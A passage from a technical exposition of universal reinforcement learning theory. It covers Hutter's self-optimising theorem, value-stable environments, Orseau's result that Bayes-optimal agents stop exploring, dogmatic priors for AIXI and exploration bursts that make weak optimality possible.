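ν(A) = E_ξ[w_ν(∞)/w_ν, counted only on A] = 0.

The quantity being averaged is never negative, so w_ν(∞) must be zero almost everywhere on A. So along almost every history, either the shortfall in ν or the posterior weight of ν goes to zero. Each product w_ν(h_t) · δ_ν(t) therefore goes to zero, and so does the whole sum.

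All this holds with ξ-probability 1. Since ξ gives every event at least w_μ times its probability under μ, any event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. The average shortfall therefore goes to zero with μ-probability 1, which completes the proof. The theorem is correct as Hutter stated it, although his lemma alone doesn't establish it.

The theorem also appears in Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence. Leike restates it with a different premise, requiring the shortfall in every ν to disappear along the histories that μ generates, which removes the mismatch by assumption. His proof still applies the lemma for fixed weights to weights that change. The missing step is in his proof for a different agent, where he shows that the posterior weights converge under ξ, and hence under μ, and that a finite set of environments keeps nearly all the weight.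 *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) has an extensive introductory chapter on the background in probability theory.

### Every history the agent may reach

Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion, because the 2005 book isn't very explicit about how the histories arise. He adds that Lattimore's 2013 version is explicit but less general.

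When the premise holds along the histories that a policy π produces, the theorem guarantees that the Bayes-optimal policy would do well if it took over from π late in such a history. This guarantee does not extend to histories that the Bayes-optimal policy produces on its own.

The bandit with γ = 0.95 shows the difference. The policy that pulls the unknown arm once and then keeps pulling the better arm satisfies the premise along its own histories. A Bayes-optimal agent that takes over from this policy chooses the better arm because the first pull has revealed which arm that is, but the same agent never pulls the unknown arm if it acts from the start.

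The premise must therefore hold along the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent itself generates. These are hard to predict, so Hutter recommends proving the premise for all action histories. The result is then as strong as the definition of self-optimising requires, but the premise is much harder to satisfy. A policy that relies on having explored well in the past does not satisfy it, because at step t the policy may have to continue from a history in which a different policy did no exploring.

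Leike rejects the idea of getting around this by running an exploring policy until the Bayes-optimal policy is close to the optimum, then switching, because an agent that doesn't know μ cannot tell when to switch.

### The version for a fixed lifetime

If the agent has a known lifetime of m steps and counts all rewards equally, the argument needs only the prior weights. Let π_m be a policy whose expected total reward is within Δ(m) of the optimum in every environment. The same two inequalities, applied at the first step, show that the Bayes-optimal agent for lifetime m loses at most

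Δ(m)/w_μ

in the true environment. There is no martingale and no question about histories, because everything starts from an empty history.

The Bayes-optimal agent can lose as much as the factor 1/w_μ allows. In the bandit with prior weight 0.01, pulling once and then keeping the better arm loses nothing if the arm is good and 0.5 if it is bad. The average loss under the prior is 0.495, so by the proof, the Bayes-optimal agent loses at most 0.495/0.01 = 49.5 on a good arm. A Bayes-optimal agent with a lifetime of 99 steps is indifferent between pulling at step 1 and never pulling. If it never pulls and the arm is good, it loses 0.5 on each of the 99 steps, for a total of 49.5, which equals the bound.

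Under the prior based on program length, an environment with a 50-bit program has a factor of around 10^15, so the guarantee is vacuous until Δ(m)/m falls below 10^(−15).

Dividing by m gives a statement about average reward. If the average shortfall of π_m goes to zero as m grows, so does that of the Bayes-optimal agent for lifetime m. Hutter acknowledges an unattractive side of this result, which is that it does not describe a single agent that improves as it gets older. Agents with lifetimes of 1,000 and 1,001 steps can follow different policies from the start, and neither has any long-run behaviour.

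The distinction matters in the holiday example, where the agents do better as m grows but the limiting policy earns nothing. Discounting avoids this problem because it defines a single policy for all time steps.

### Meeting the premise in ergodic Markov decision processes

The theorem is useful only if someone can supply the sequence of policies. Hutter does so for ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. He requires only that some policy visits every state infinitely often, whereas other authors often require this of every policy. His condition therefore allows environments where an agent could stay in a poor region forever, provided it can always leave.

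Policy π_t ignores the history. It takes random actions for n steps, counts how often each action led from each state to each other state, and uses these frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities. From then on it follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact.

Random actions reach every state eventually. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and T_min the smallest transition probability above zero. A path between two states needs at most S − 1 transitions. At each one, the agent picks the right action with probability 1/A and the environment makes the right move with probability at least T_min. A random run of that length therefore succeeds with probability at least (T_min/A)^(S−1). It follows that in n steps every possible transition occurs on average at least

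(n/S) · (T_min/A)^S

times. This grows in proportion to n, so the errors in the estimates shrink like 1/√n. Hutter then uses the fact that similar processes have similar optimal policies and values, but he gives this part only as a sketch.

The proportion can be tiny. With three states, two actions and T_min = 0.1, the guaranteed rate for each transition is one in 24,000 steps, and with ten states it is one in about 10^14. These are worst cases, and a sensible explorer would do far better than random actions, but the theorem requires only that the count grow without limit.

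The experiment also costs reward. In the worst case the agent earns nothing for n steps when it could have earned 1 at each, so the cost is at most the share of the remaining weight that these steps carry:

(Γ_t − Γ_{t+n})/Γ_t.

The table gives this share for an experiment of 100 steps, using the approximate tail sums from earlier for the subgeometric and near-harmonic weights.

| Weights | Started at age 100 | At age 10,000 | At age 1,000,000 |
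|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Subgeometric | 98% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Quadratic | 50% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Near-harmonic | 13% | 0.11% | 0.0007% |

Hutter's condition is that γ_{t+1}/γ_t goes to 1. As shown earlier, the quasi-horizon then grows without limit, so γ_t/Γ_t goes to zero. Since

Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t = 1 − γ_t/Γ_t,

the tail sum hardly changes over one step, and therefore also over any fixed number of steps. An experiment of fixed length n costs less and less as the agent ages.

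The estimates become exact only if n grows with t. It can grow slowly enough that the experiment takes up a shrinking share of the remaining weight, for example by increasing from n to n + 1 only when the longer experiment would take up less than 1/(n + 1) of that weight. Under quadratic weights, an experiment of √t steps is short enough, since it takes up about 1/√t of the remaining weight. Under subgeometric weights it would be too long, because the quasi-horizon is only about 2√t. An experiment of t^(1/4) steps is short enough there, and at age 10,000 it lasts 10 steps and takes up about 5% of the remaining weight. The schedule depends only on the discount, so the same sequence of policies works for every environment in the class.

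Power, subgeometric and near-harmonic weights all satisfy the ratio condition. Under geometric weights, an experiment of n steps takes up a share 1 − γ^n of the remaining weight at every age, so more accurate estimates always require a larger share. The premise then fails even for simple classes such as bandits, which are a special case of ergodic Markov decision processes.

This construction and the theorem together show that the Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimising for every finite or countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes, provided that the ratio of successive weights goes to 1. Hutter described the resulting policy as the first purely Bayesian one that is self-optimising and also keeps to its own plans. Earlier policies were designed by hand, or were Bayesian with either a lifetime fixed in advance or geometric weights. Those with geometric weights can't be self-optimising.

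An agent that took the first action of π_1 at step 1, of π_2 at step 2 and so on would perform poorly, because it would start a new experiment at every step and act at random forever. The Bayes-optimal agent avoids this because it remembers what it has learned.

There are uncountably many ergodic Markov decision processes, so a countable class can't contain them all. Hutter suggests using those whose transition probabilities are rational or computable, which come arbitrarily close to all the others. He adds that most of the results extend to continuous families under mild conditions.

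### How fast the average shortfall falls

Hutter gives a convergence rate for a fixed lifetime of m steps. An experiment of n steps loses at most a fraction n/m of the lifetime's reward, and errors in the estimates cause a further loss of order 1/√n afterwards. The two losses balance when n is about m^(2/3), and each is then of order m^(−1/3). With a lifetime of one million steps, the experiment lasts about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the lifetime.

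The shortfall of π_m in environment ν is then at most c_ν · m^(−1/3), where c_ν depends on the environment. If M is finite, there is a largest c_ν, so the Bayes-optimal agent's average shortfall also falls at least as fast as m^(−1/3). If M is infinite, the c_ν may have no upper limit, but the proof still gives the same rate if their average under the prior, Σ_ν w_ν · c_ν, is finite. Otherwise it gives convergence without a rate.

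Hutter didn't try to find the best exponent, and it can be improved. Leike reports a 2009 result by Auer and colleagues, whose algorithm for ergodic Markov decision processes has a total loss that grows roughly like √m. Using that algorithm in place of the simple experiment reduces the average shortfall to about m^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. By the theorem, the Bayes-optimal agents for a finite class must match this rate, again with a factor of 1/w_μ. Finding a better algorithm therefore improves the guarantee for the Bayes-optimal agent without changing the agent's behaviour.

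### The ratio condition is stronger than the cost bound needs

The bound on the reward lost to experiments relies only on γ_t/Γ_t going to zero. The ratio condition implies this, but the converse is false. Hutter (2006) gives a counterexample in which the weights drop to a quarter after every power of two.

Under these weights, an experiment of fixed length still takes a smaller and smaller share of the remaining weight as the agent ages. A 100-step experiment takes 5.0% if it begins at step 1,024, just before such a drop, and 0.005% if it begins at step 1,048,576. The drop affects all later weights too, at least until the next drop, so the coming steps don't gain importance relative to the rest of the future.

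The weaker condition, that Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t goes to 1, holds exactly when H_t(ε) grows without limit for every ε below 1. If the ratio goes to 1, the share of Γ_t left after any fixed number of steps eventually exceeds ε, so the horizon eventually exceeds that number of steps. Conversely, if the horizon eventually exceeds one step for every ε below 1, then the ratio eventually exceeds every such ε, so it goes to 1. Leike states the ergodic result with a growing effective horizon as the condition.

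If a discount fails the ratio condition, a designer should therefore compute γ_t/Γ_t before rejecting it.

### Beyond Markov decision processes

In a process of order k, the next percept depends on the last k percepts and actions. The same construction works if each block of k percepts and actions is treated as a single state, provided that the agent can reach every state again. Hutter also lists prediction problems, repeated games and certain processes with hidden states among the classes that admit self-optimising policies, but does not give the proofs.

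A repeated game is easy if each round starts afresh. A bad move in round 10 affects only that round, so the agent can try out strategies and keep the best one. It can't do this safely if the opponent punishes a single betrayal for ever.

In all these examples, the agent can recover from its experiments. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, turned this observation into a condition that doesn't mention states. They measure success by long-run average reward and compare the learner with an agent that acted optimally from step 1. This standard is stricter than the one above, where the informed agent inherits the learner's mistakes. A learner in an inescapable trap now fails, so the condition has to rule out traps.

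They call an environment value-stable if an agent that knows it can make up for k bad steps at a cost that is small compared with k. More exactly, let r^∗_1, r^∗_2, … be numbers whose average converges to the best attainable average reward. One can think of them as the expected rewards of an agent that has always acted optimally. For every history before step k, there must be a policy whose rewards r_k, r_{k+1}, … satisfy

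P(Σ (r^∗_i − r_i) > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε),

where the sum runs from i = k to k + n. The term d(k, ε) is the lasting cost of the bad start, and d(k, ε)/k must go to zero as k grows. The term nε allows for chance, and φ(n, ε) must have a finite sum over n and be the same for all histories.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimising policy in their sense. Their learner keeps a current hypothesis about the environment and a rival that predicts a higher average reward. It acts optimally for one until its average reward is close to the predicted value, then does the same for the other, and it uses a smaller tolerance each time. Because the two predicted averages differ, the learner can't keep alternating for ever and eventually discards one hypothesis. Value-stability ensures that the reward it loses by acting on a false rival is a vanishing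 share of its total reward.

If the environments are random, no finite history strictly contradicts a hypothesis. The learner therefore computes ν(h_t)/ξ(h_t), the posterior weight of ν divided by its prior weight, and discards ν when this ratio falls below a threshold that goes to zero over time. The ratio for the true environment stays bounded away from zero, so the learner can discard that environment only finitely often.

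Ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states are value-stable. However long the agent has acted badly, it only has to return to a state that the optimal policy visits, and the expected time for this doesn't depend on k. Value-stable environments can also have infinitely many states. Ryabko and Hutter describe a row of arms numbered 0, 1, 2, …, where the agent can pull the current arm, move up by one arm, or go down. Moves earn no reward. If going down always leads back to arm 0, the environment is value-stable. An optimal agent can keep to the first √t arms or so until step t, so an agent that has acted badly until step 10,000 needs only about 100 moves to catch up.

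This may fail if going down leads to the next lower arm. Suppose that arm 0 always pays 1 and all the others pay nothing. An agent that has moved up 10,000 times needs 10,000 moves to return, so the reward lost in recovering is as large as k. Such an environment is still recoverable, meaning that after any history the agent can still attain the best long-run average reward. For countable classes of recoverable environments, Ryabko and Hutter prove the weaker result that some policy's average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best value again and again, though it may fall well below it in between.

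The requirement that the reward lost during recovery grow more slowly than k can't be dropped. Ryabko and Hutter show this with a class of environments in which action a always gives a reward of 1. In environment ν_0, action b gives no reward. In ν_s, for s = 1, 2, 3, …, action b gives a reward of 2 once the agent has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total, and gives no reward otherwise.

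To find out whether it is in ν_s, the agent has to take b for about as long as it has taken a so far. One such test isn't enough, because it can fail if the agent has not yet taken a often enough for that s. An agent that does well in every ν_s must therefore keep repeating the test forever if it is in ν_0. By the end of each test it has spent at least half its life on b, so its average reward in ν_0 repeatedly falls to 1/2 or lower, when it could have been 1.

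Without ν_0, the class has a self-optimising policy. The agent can repeat the tests with longer and longer runs until one succeeds, as one eventually must, and then take b forever. None of the remaining environments is value-stable, so value-stability is sufficient but not necessary. The class must also be countable. For every predictor there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step, so no policy can learn to predict all sequences, even though each sequence is a value-stable environment.

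Ryabko and Hutter also treat environments with traps, by lowering the target to the average reward an agent can still attain after the worst possible history. For countable classes that satisfy a matching version of value-stability, some policy achieves at least that much. The target is zero in an environment where one wrong action ends all rewards, and every policy meets it.

These results are about a learner that Ryabko and Hutter built for the purpose. They point out that long-run average and discounted value agree under quite general conditions, so the guarantee extends to discounted rewards, but it doesn't automatically extend to the Bayes-optimal agent. The 2002 theorem requires policies that come close to the optimum in discounted value from every history as t grows, so a learner starting at step t must finish most of its learning within its horizon at that step. Value-stability limits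 how long an informed agent needs to recover, but not how long an uninformed one needs to learn.

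## What no agent can achieve across all computable environments

The guarantees so far depend on the agent being able to recover from its experiments. The class of all computable environments, for which Hutter defined AIXI, includes many where recovery is impossible.

### A door that opens one way

An agent is in a room where it receives a reward of 0.5 at every step. It can leave through a door but can't come back. In environment ν_1, the door leads to a garden where the reward is 1 at every step, starting with the step on which the agent leaves. In ν_2, it leads to a pit where the reward is 0 forever. A short program can simulate either environment, so both belong to the class.

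Suppose the agent has stayed in the room until step t. It has seen the same percepts in either environment, so its policy can't treat the two differently. Let D be the expected share of the remaining weight that falls on steps the agent will spend outside the room. In ν_1 the policy's value is 0.5 + 0.5 · D and the best possible value is 1. In ν_2 its value is 0.5 − 0.5 · D and the best is 0.5. The shortfalls are therefore

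0.5 · (1 − D) in ν_1 and 0.5 · D in ν_2.

A policy's shortfalls in the two environments add up to 0.5 for every policy, at every age and under every discount, so they can't both go to zero. No policy is therefore self-optimising for a class that contains both environments. Hutter's theorem requires a sequence of policies whose shortfall goes to zero in every environment, and none exists here. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments.

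In the bandit, one pull of the unknown arm settled the question, using one step. Going through the door settles it just as fast, but a mistake forfeits all the remaining discount weight. A Bayes-optimal agent leaves on its first step if the garden has a prior weight above 0.5, and stays forever if the weight is below 0.5. It learns nothing by staying, and a longer horizon equally increases what it could gain or lose by leaving.

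### Two weaker standards

In their 2011 paper, Lattimore and Hutter define two standards that consider only the history the agent itself produces. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal for M if, for every μ in M, the shortfall V^∗_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) goes to zero with probability 1 along the history that π produces in μ. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall does:

(1/n) · Σ_{t=1}^{n} [V^∗_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t)] → 0 as n → ∞.

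| Standard | Histories that count | What has to go to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Self-optimising | all, whoever chose the actions | the shortfall at step t |
| Strongly asymptotically optimal | the policy's own | the shortfall at step t |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal | the policy's own | the average shortfall up to step n |

A self-optimising policy is strongly optimal, and a strongly optimal policy is weakly optimal. Under the weak standard, the agent may make serious mistakes for ever, as long as the fraction of time it spends making them tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter admit that the average looks somewhat arbitrary. A stricter standard could allow far fewer mistakes, for example a number that grows more slowly than log n, but they chose the weakest version that still made sense to them. Leike also considers a version in which the expected shortfall goes to zero.

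Leaving the room at once is strongly optimal for the pair of environments above. It earns 1 at every step in the garden. In the pit, its shortfall is zero from step 2 on, because these standards, like the self-optimising one, do not penalise a policy for having fallen into a trap. The cautious policy of never leaving fails even the weak standard, because its shortfall stays at 0.5 in the garden. Leike and Hutter point out that a policy can even become weakly optimal by walking into traps.

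### No strongly optimal policy for a computable discount

Lattimore and Hutter prove three negative results about the class of all deterministic computable environments. They consider deterministic policies, which always take the same action after the same history. The first result is that no policy is strongly optimal for this class if the discount is computable.

Suppose some policy π is self-optimising in every computable environment. Consider an environment μ with two actions, "up", which gives reward 0.5, and "down", which gives reward 0. Let L_t be the length of the shortest run of steps, starting at t, that accounts for more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With geometric weights and γ = 0.95, L_t is 6 for every t, while with quadratic weights it is just over t/3.

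If π chooses down for L_t steps in a row from step t, it receives zero reward on steps carrying more than a quarter of the weight and at most 0.5 on the rest. Its value at step t is therefore below 3/8, and its shortfall is above 1/8. Since the shortfall goes to zero, π makes only finitely many such runs. Let T be a step after the start of the last such run.

Now let ν be an environment that matches μ, except that the last down of any full run of downs started at step T or later gives a reward of 1, as does every down after it. The policy π never completes such a run, so it receives the same rewards as in μ and its value is at most 0.5. At any step t ≥ T, an informed agent would take down from then on. It would receive nothing for L_t − 1 steps, which carry at most a quarter of the weight, and 1 at each step afterwards, for a value of at least 0.75. The policy π therefore falls short by at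 least 1/4 at every step from T on, which contradicts the assumption.

In μ, a strongly optimal agent has to stop making long tests of the bad action. Once it has stopped, it can't notice that the bad action has become a good one.

The discount must be computable because ν depends on the run lengths L_t. Lattimore and Hutter suspect that strongly optimal policies exist for some uncomputable discounts, but only pathological ones. Hutter's universal discount, 2^(−K(t)), is uncomputable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

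Leike emphasises that the result holds only for deterministic policies. When such a policy starts a long run of downs, its value already includes the reward lost over the whole run. A randomised policy may complete a long run even though it was unlikely to continue at each step, so its expected value can stay high throughout. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) present an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided its horizon is bounded.

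### No computable policy is even weakly optimal

The second result holds for every discount. For any computable policy π, there is an environment that runs the program for π at each step to predict its action, then gives a reward of 0 if the agent takes that action and 1 otherwise. This environment is computable because π is. In it, π always receives 0 while an informed agent always receives 1, so the average shortfall is 1.

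Lattimore and Hutter don't find this very troubling, because the environment is about as complex as the policy and the world doesn't usually work against one particular agent. A more realistic danger is an environment that contains another learning agent, since the two could drive each other to ever greater complexity. The argument fails if the policy uses true random numbers, because no program can then predict its actions. They left open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely.

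AIXI escapes this argument because it is uncomputable.

### Quadratic weights rule out weak optimality

The third result is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under quadratic weights, γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)). The proof again uses two environments that π can't tell apart, but the bad action now loses less reward and the runs are longer.

In μ, up pays 1/2 and down pays 1/2 − ε, with ε = 1/4. Suppose π is weakly optimal and yet, for infinitely many t, takes down at every step from t to 2t − 1. At a step s in the first half of such a run, the rest of the run carries a share

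1 − s/(2t) ≥ 1/4

of the remaining weight. Each step of the run pays 1/4 less than the best action would, so the shortfall at s is at least 1/16. The first half of the run makes up at least a quarter of all steps up to 2t, so the average shortfall up to then is at least 1/64. If this happens infinitely often, the average can't go to zero. So π makes only finitely many such runs, and some step T lies beyond the last one.

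In ν, down keeps paying 1/4 until the agent has taken it at every step from some t ≥ T to 2t − 1. After that it pays 1. Up always pays 1/2. Since π never completes a run, it earns the same as in μ and its value is at most 1/2. An informed agent at step t ≥ T takes down from then on. Half of the remaining weight falls on the run and half on the time after it, so this agent's value is

1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1 = 5/8.

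The shortfall of π is at least 1/8 at every step from T on, so the average shortfall doesn't go to zero and π isn't weakly optimal.

(The printed definition of ν appears to swap the two actions: before the reward is unlocked, it gives 1/2 for down and 1/2 − ε for up. The policy would then notice a change at step T and the proof would fail. The calculation that follows in the paper uses the values given here. The printed runs are also one step longer, which makes no difference in the limit.)

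Lattimore and Hutter expected the result to extend to other computable discounts whose horizon is proportional to age. Leike cites such a theorem from Lattimore's 2013 thesis. It states that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal if, for some ε, the ratio of the horizon H_t(ε) to t does not tend to zero. This condition holds for every power discount and for the near-harmonic weights.

Legg and Hutter proposed removing the discount and bounding the total reward instead. Lattimore and Hutter say that all three negative results still hold in that setting, but their positive result for geometric weights no longer holds.

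### Why a longer horizon stops helping

In ergodic Markov decision processes, an experiment of fixed length sacrifices a smaller share of future reward as the horizon grows. But in the class of all computable environments, an agent may have to take a run of bad actions as long as the horizon itself to reach a reward, so the experiment it needs grows in proportion to the horizon.

One failed test isn't enough, because the reward may become available later. Leike illustrates this with a class of environments in which a path to a good state opens at step k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, or never opens. To find out whether the path is open, the agent has to follow it for a whole effective horizon without reward. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the agent has to keep testing forever.

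Under any discount, such a test puts a fixed share of the remaining weight at risk when it starts, so deterministic policies can't be strongly optimal even with geometric weights. Weak optimality averages over steps, so it depends on how much of its life the agent spends on tests. With γ = 0.95, a test of 14 steps covers half the remaining weight at any age, and an agent that tests less and less often spends a share of its time on tests that shrinks towards zero. With quadratic weights, a test that covers half the remaining weight runs from age t to age 2t, so when it ends it has taken up half the agent's life.

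The next table uses half-weight horizons for the length of a test. The fourth column covers the Bayes-optimal agent, and the last covers any deterministic policy.

| Weights | Test started at age 10,000 | Share of life spent on it by its end | Self-optimising in ergodic Markov decision processes | Weak optimality possible in all deterministic computable environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 14 steps | 0.14% | no | yes |
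| Subgeometric | about 139 steps | 1.4% | yes | yes |
| Quadratic | 10,000 steps | 50% | yes | no |
| Near-harmonic | about 100 million steps | 99.99% | yes | no |

Subgeometric weights allow both guarantees because their horizon grows without limit but shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the agent's age. The weakly optimal policies in the last column all add exploration to the actions they would choose based on their model of the environment alone.

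### Bayesian agents stop exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior over the class is weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way. The result also holds for geometric discounting, where other policies are weakly optimal, so the failure in that case is due to the Bayes-optimal agent rather than the class.

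Leike's version of the proof starts with a deterministic environment μ. Action β gives a reward of 0.5. Action α, taken at step t, starts a stretch without reward that lasts until at most a share 1/t of the discount weight remaining at step t is left, and then returns the agent to the start. An agent about to take α at step t therefore has a true value of at most 1/t. A stretch that begins at step 100 lasts 90 steps with γ = 0.95 and 9,900 steps with quadratic weights.

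The Bayes-optimal agent takes α only finitely often in μ. If it took α infinitely often, the mixture's forecast of the agent's value at those steps would have to go to zero, because the forecast approaches the true value by Leike's convergence theorem, described earlier. However, μ is deterministic, so it gives every percept it produces a probability of 1, and its posterior weight never falls below the prior weight w_μ. Since the agent could always take β for a value of 0.5 in μ, the best value in the mixture, and therefore the forecast for the Bayes-optimal agent, is at least 0.5 · w_μ.

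With w_μ = 0.01, for example, the forecast is at least 0.005 whenever the agent can choose between the two actions. If the agent takes α after step 400, its true value is below 0.0025. By the convergence theorem, errors that large occur only finitely often, so the agent stops taking α at some step t_0.

Another environment could match μ up to t_0 but afterwards give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes α. The Bayes-optimal agent never discovers this, so it receives 0.5 at every later step when it could receive 1, and both its shortfall and its long-run average shortfall are 0.5. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

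*Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau's journal paper, still describes AIXI's behaviour as the most rational. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a simplified example in which a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early. But if it explores at step 100 or later, the chance that further exploration will help is too small to justify the lost reward. By its own prior and weights, the agent is right to stop, as the geometric agent was in the bandit. More patient weights fixed the problem in the bandit, but they don't fix it here.

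### Priors that forbid exploration

Orseau's agent explores for a while and then stops. Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of prior can keep AIXI from exploring at all. AIXI's prior depends on a universal machine, in effect the programming language that determines how long each environment's program is.

To construct what they call a dogmatic prior, choose any computable policy π_0 and a small ε > 0. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π_0, and pays 0 for ever after any other action. The new mixture is

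ξ′ = (1/2) · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

It still gives positive weight to every environment in the class. (The weights add up to less than 1, which Leike and Hutter allow.) As long as the agent follows π_0, both parts make the same predictions, so no percept changes their relative weights of 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Any other action is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value in the new mixture is at most

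ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

The agent therefore follows π_0 as long as that policy's value under ξ is above ε. With ε = 0.01, it will keep following π_0 for a value of 0.02 even if another action is worth 0.9 under ξ alone, because the threat of ν reduces that 0.9 to about 0.009. It never discovers that the threat is empty, because it would have to deviate from π_0 to find out.

With such a prior, AIXI can stay forever with any bandit arm, or in any loop of a Markov decision process, that has a positive expected reward. In a task where it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, it can follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. An agent with a horizon of one step would still predict well in this task, because threats to later rewards don't affect its choices. The prior also does no lasting harm to an agent with a growing horizon if the class contains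 only ergodic Markov decision processes, because these have no inescapable punishment.

Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes all policies equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. With two actions, 0 and 1, the universal machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key, and swaps the agent's action at step i whenever the i-th bit of the key is 1. All keys have equal weight, so every sequence of resulting actions is equally likely, whatever the agent does. Its actions therefore don't affect what it expects during its lifetime, and rewards after step m don't count. Every policy is Bayes-optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

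These results also undermine Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which averages a policy's value over all environments in the class, weighted by the prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score under its own prior but can score close to the minimum under another.

### Pareto optimality loses its content

Hutter's theorem that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal still holds in this class, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is Pareto optimal too.

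Suppose that a policy π′ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can produce. We can construct an environment that reproduces the percepts of the first such history, then gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and 0 at every step otherwise. Both policies receive the same rewards up to that action. Afterwards π always receives 1 and π′ always receives 0, so π′ does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

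The environment needs to store only a finite history and one action, so it is computable even if π isn't. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", and every policy has enough of them that no other policy dominates it. Leike's thesis extends the proof to stochastic policies.

In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality can still rule out some policies. In the bandit with one known and one unknown arm, a policy that keeps pulling the unknown arm after it has given a reward of 0 isn't Pareto optimal, because switching to the known arm would do better if the unknown arm is bad and no worse if it is good. The class of all computable environments also contains environments where switching leads to low reward forever, so even this policy is Pareto optimal in that class.

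### Whether a better prior would help

The obvious defence of AIXI is that nobody would choose such priors. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind them "should be considered unnatural", but it is hard to define a natural machine. One proposal is to require short translations in both directions between the machine and an ordinary reference machine.

This test works against the prior that makes all policies equal, whose machine needs m extra bits to run an ordinary program, or 1,000 bits for a lifetime of 1,000 steps. It does little against the dogmatic prior, whose machine needs only about log_2(1/ε) extra bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the translation mainly has to describe the reference machine, the policy π_0 and ε, which takes few bits if π_0 is as simple as "do nothing". The test also depends on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter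 report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid this dependence by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

In the forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant accepts that a ridiculous universal prior leads to ridiculously slow learning, and concludes that there is only a "fuzzy domain" of good priors. Another asks for a definition of the more specific prior that would be good enough. Leike and Hutter's results show that a prior can give every computable environment a positive weight and still be useless, so this is a fair request.

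A good definition would rule out the dogmatic prior, but Orseau's theorem would still hold, because it applies to every prior that gives all computable environments positive weight. With a better prior the agent may explore more sensibly, but in some environments it will still stop exploring too soon. To be weakly optimal, an agent has to explore even when doing so lowers its expected discounted reward under its prior.

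## Adding exploration that matches the horizon

If an agent explores more than its prior recommends, each exploratory test has to last about as long as the effective horizon. The agent also has to keep testing forever, but rarely enough that the lost reward becomes negligible. The discount determines whether a single schedule can meet all these requirements.

### Random bursts

Lattimore and Hutter gave the first such policy in 2011, for environments with two actions. The agent has a list μ_1, μ_2, … of all deterministic computable environments. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of log n steps in which it chooses each action by coin flip. Outside these bursts, it acts optimally for the first environment on the list that fits the whole history. With natural logarithms, the agent starts on average about 14 bursts in its first million steps and spends fewer than 100 steps on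 them.

Under geometric weights, this policy is weakly optimal with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment. The proof first shows that the agent eventually stops changing its model. The agent drops an environment only when a percept contradicts it, and no percept ever contradicts the true environment μ. If μ is seventh on the list, the agent changes its model at most six times.

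Suppose the agent settles on ν, and call a step bad if the optimal policy for ν is worth much less in μ than the best policy. There is then a fixed number h such that following either the optimal policy for μ or the one for ν for h steps would contradict ν. If neither did, the two environments would agree about both policies over those steps, and the optimal policy for ν would be nearly optimal in μ. (The printed lemma claims this for μ's policy alone. That fails if ν is wrong only about its own policy, but then the agent exposes ν by following it.)

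The agent starts about 0.69 bursts on average between steps n and 2n, however large n is. If bad steps remained a fixed share of its life, infinitely many bursts would start on them. Bursts eventually last longer than h steps, and each then has at least about a 2^(−h) chance of reproducing the sequence that contradicts ν. One of them would succeed, so bad steps must become rare.

This can take an extremely long time. With γ = 0.95 and h = 14, bursts are long enough only after step 1.2 million, and each then has a 1 in 16,384 chance of producing a given sequence. To start 16,384 such bursts, the agent would need to reach a step number with more than 7,000 digits.

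Single random actions at the same rate would not be enough. Suppose a reward becomes available only after the agent moves down twice in a row, and the agent takes a random action with probability 1/n at step n. The expected number of pairs of random down moves from step 100 onwards is 1/400, so the agent will probably never find the reward. Lattimore and Hutter say that bursts are required, which is true at this rate. Under geometric weights, single actions would work at the higher rate of 1/ln n, because every fixed-length sequence of random actions would keep occurring forever while the share of random actions still went to zero.

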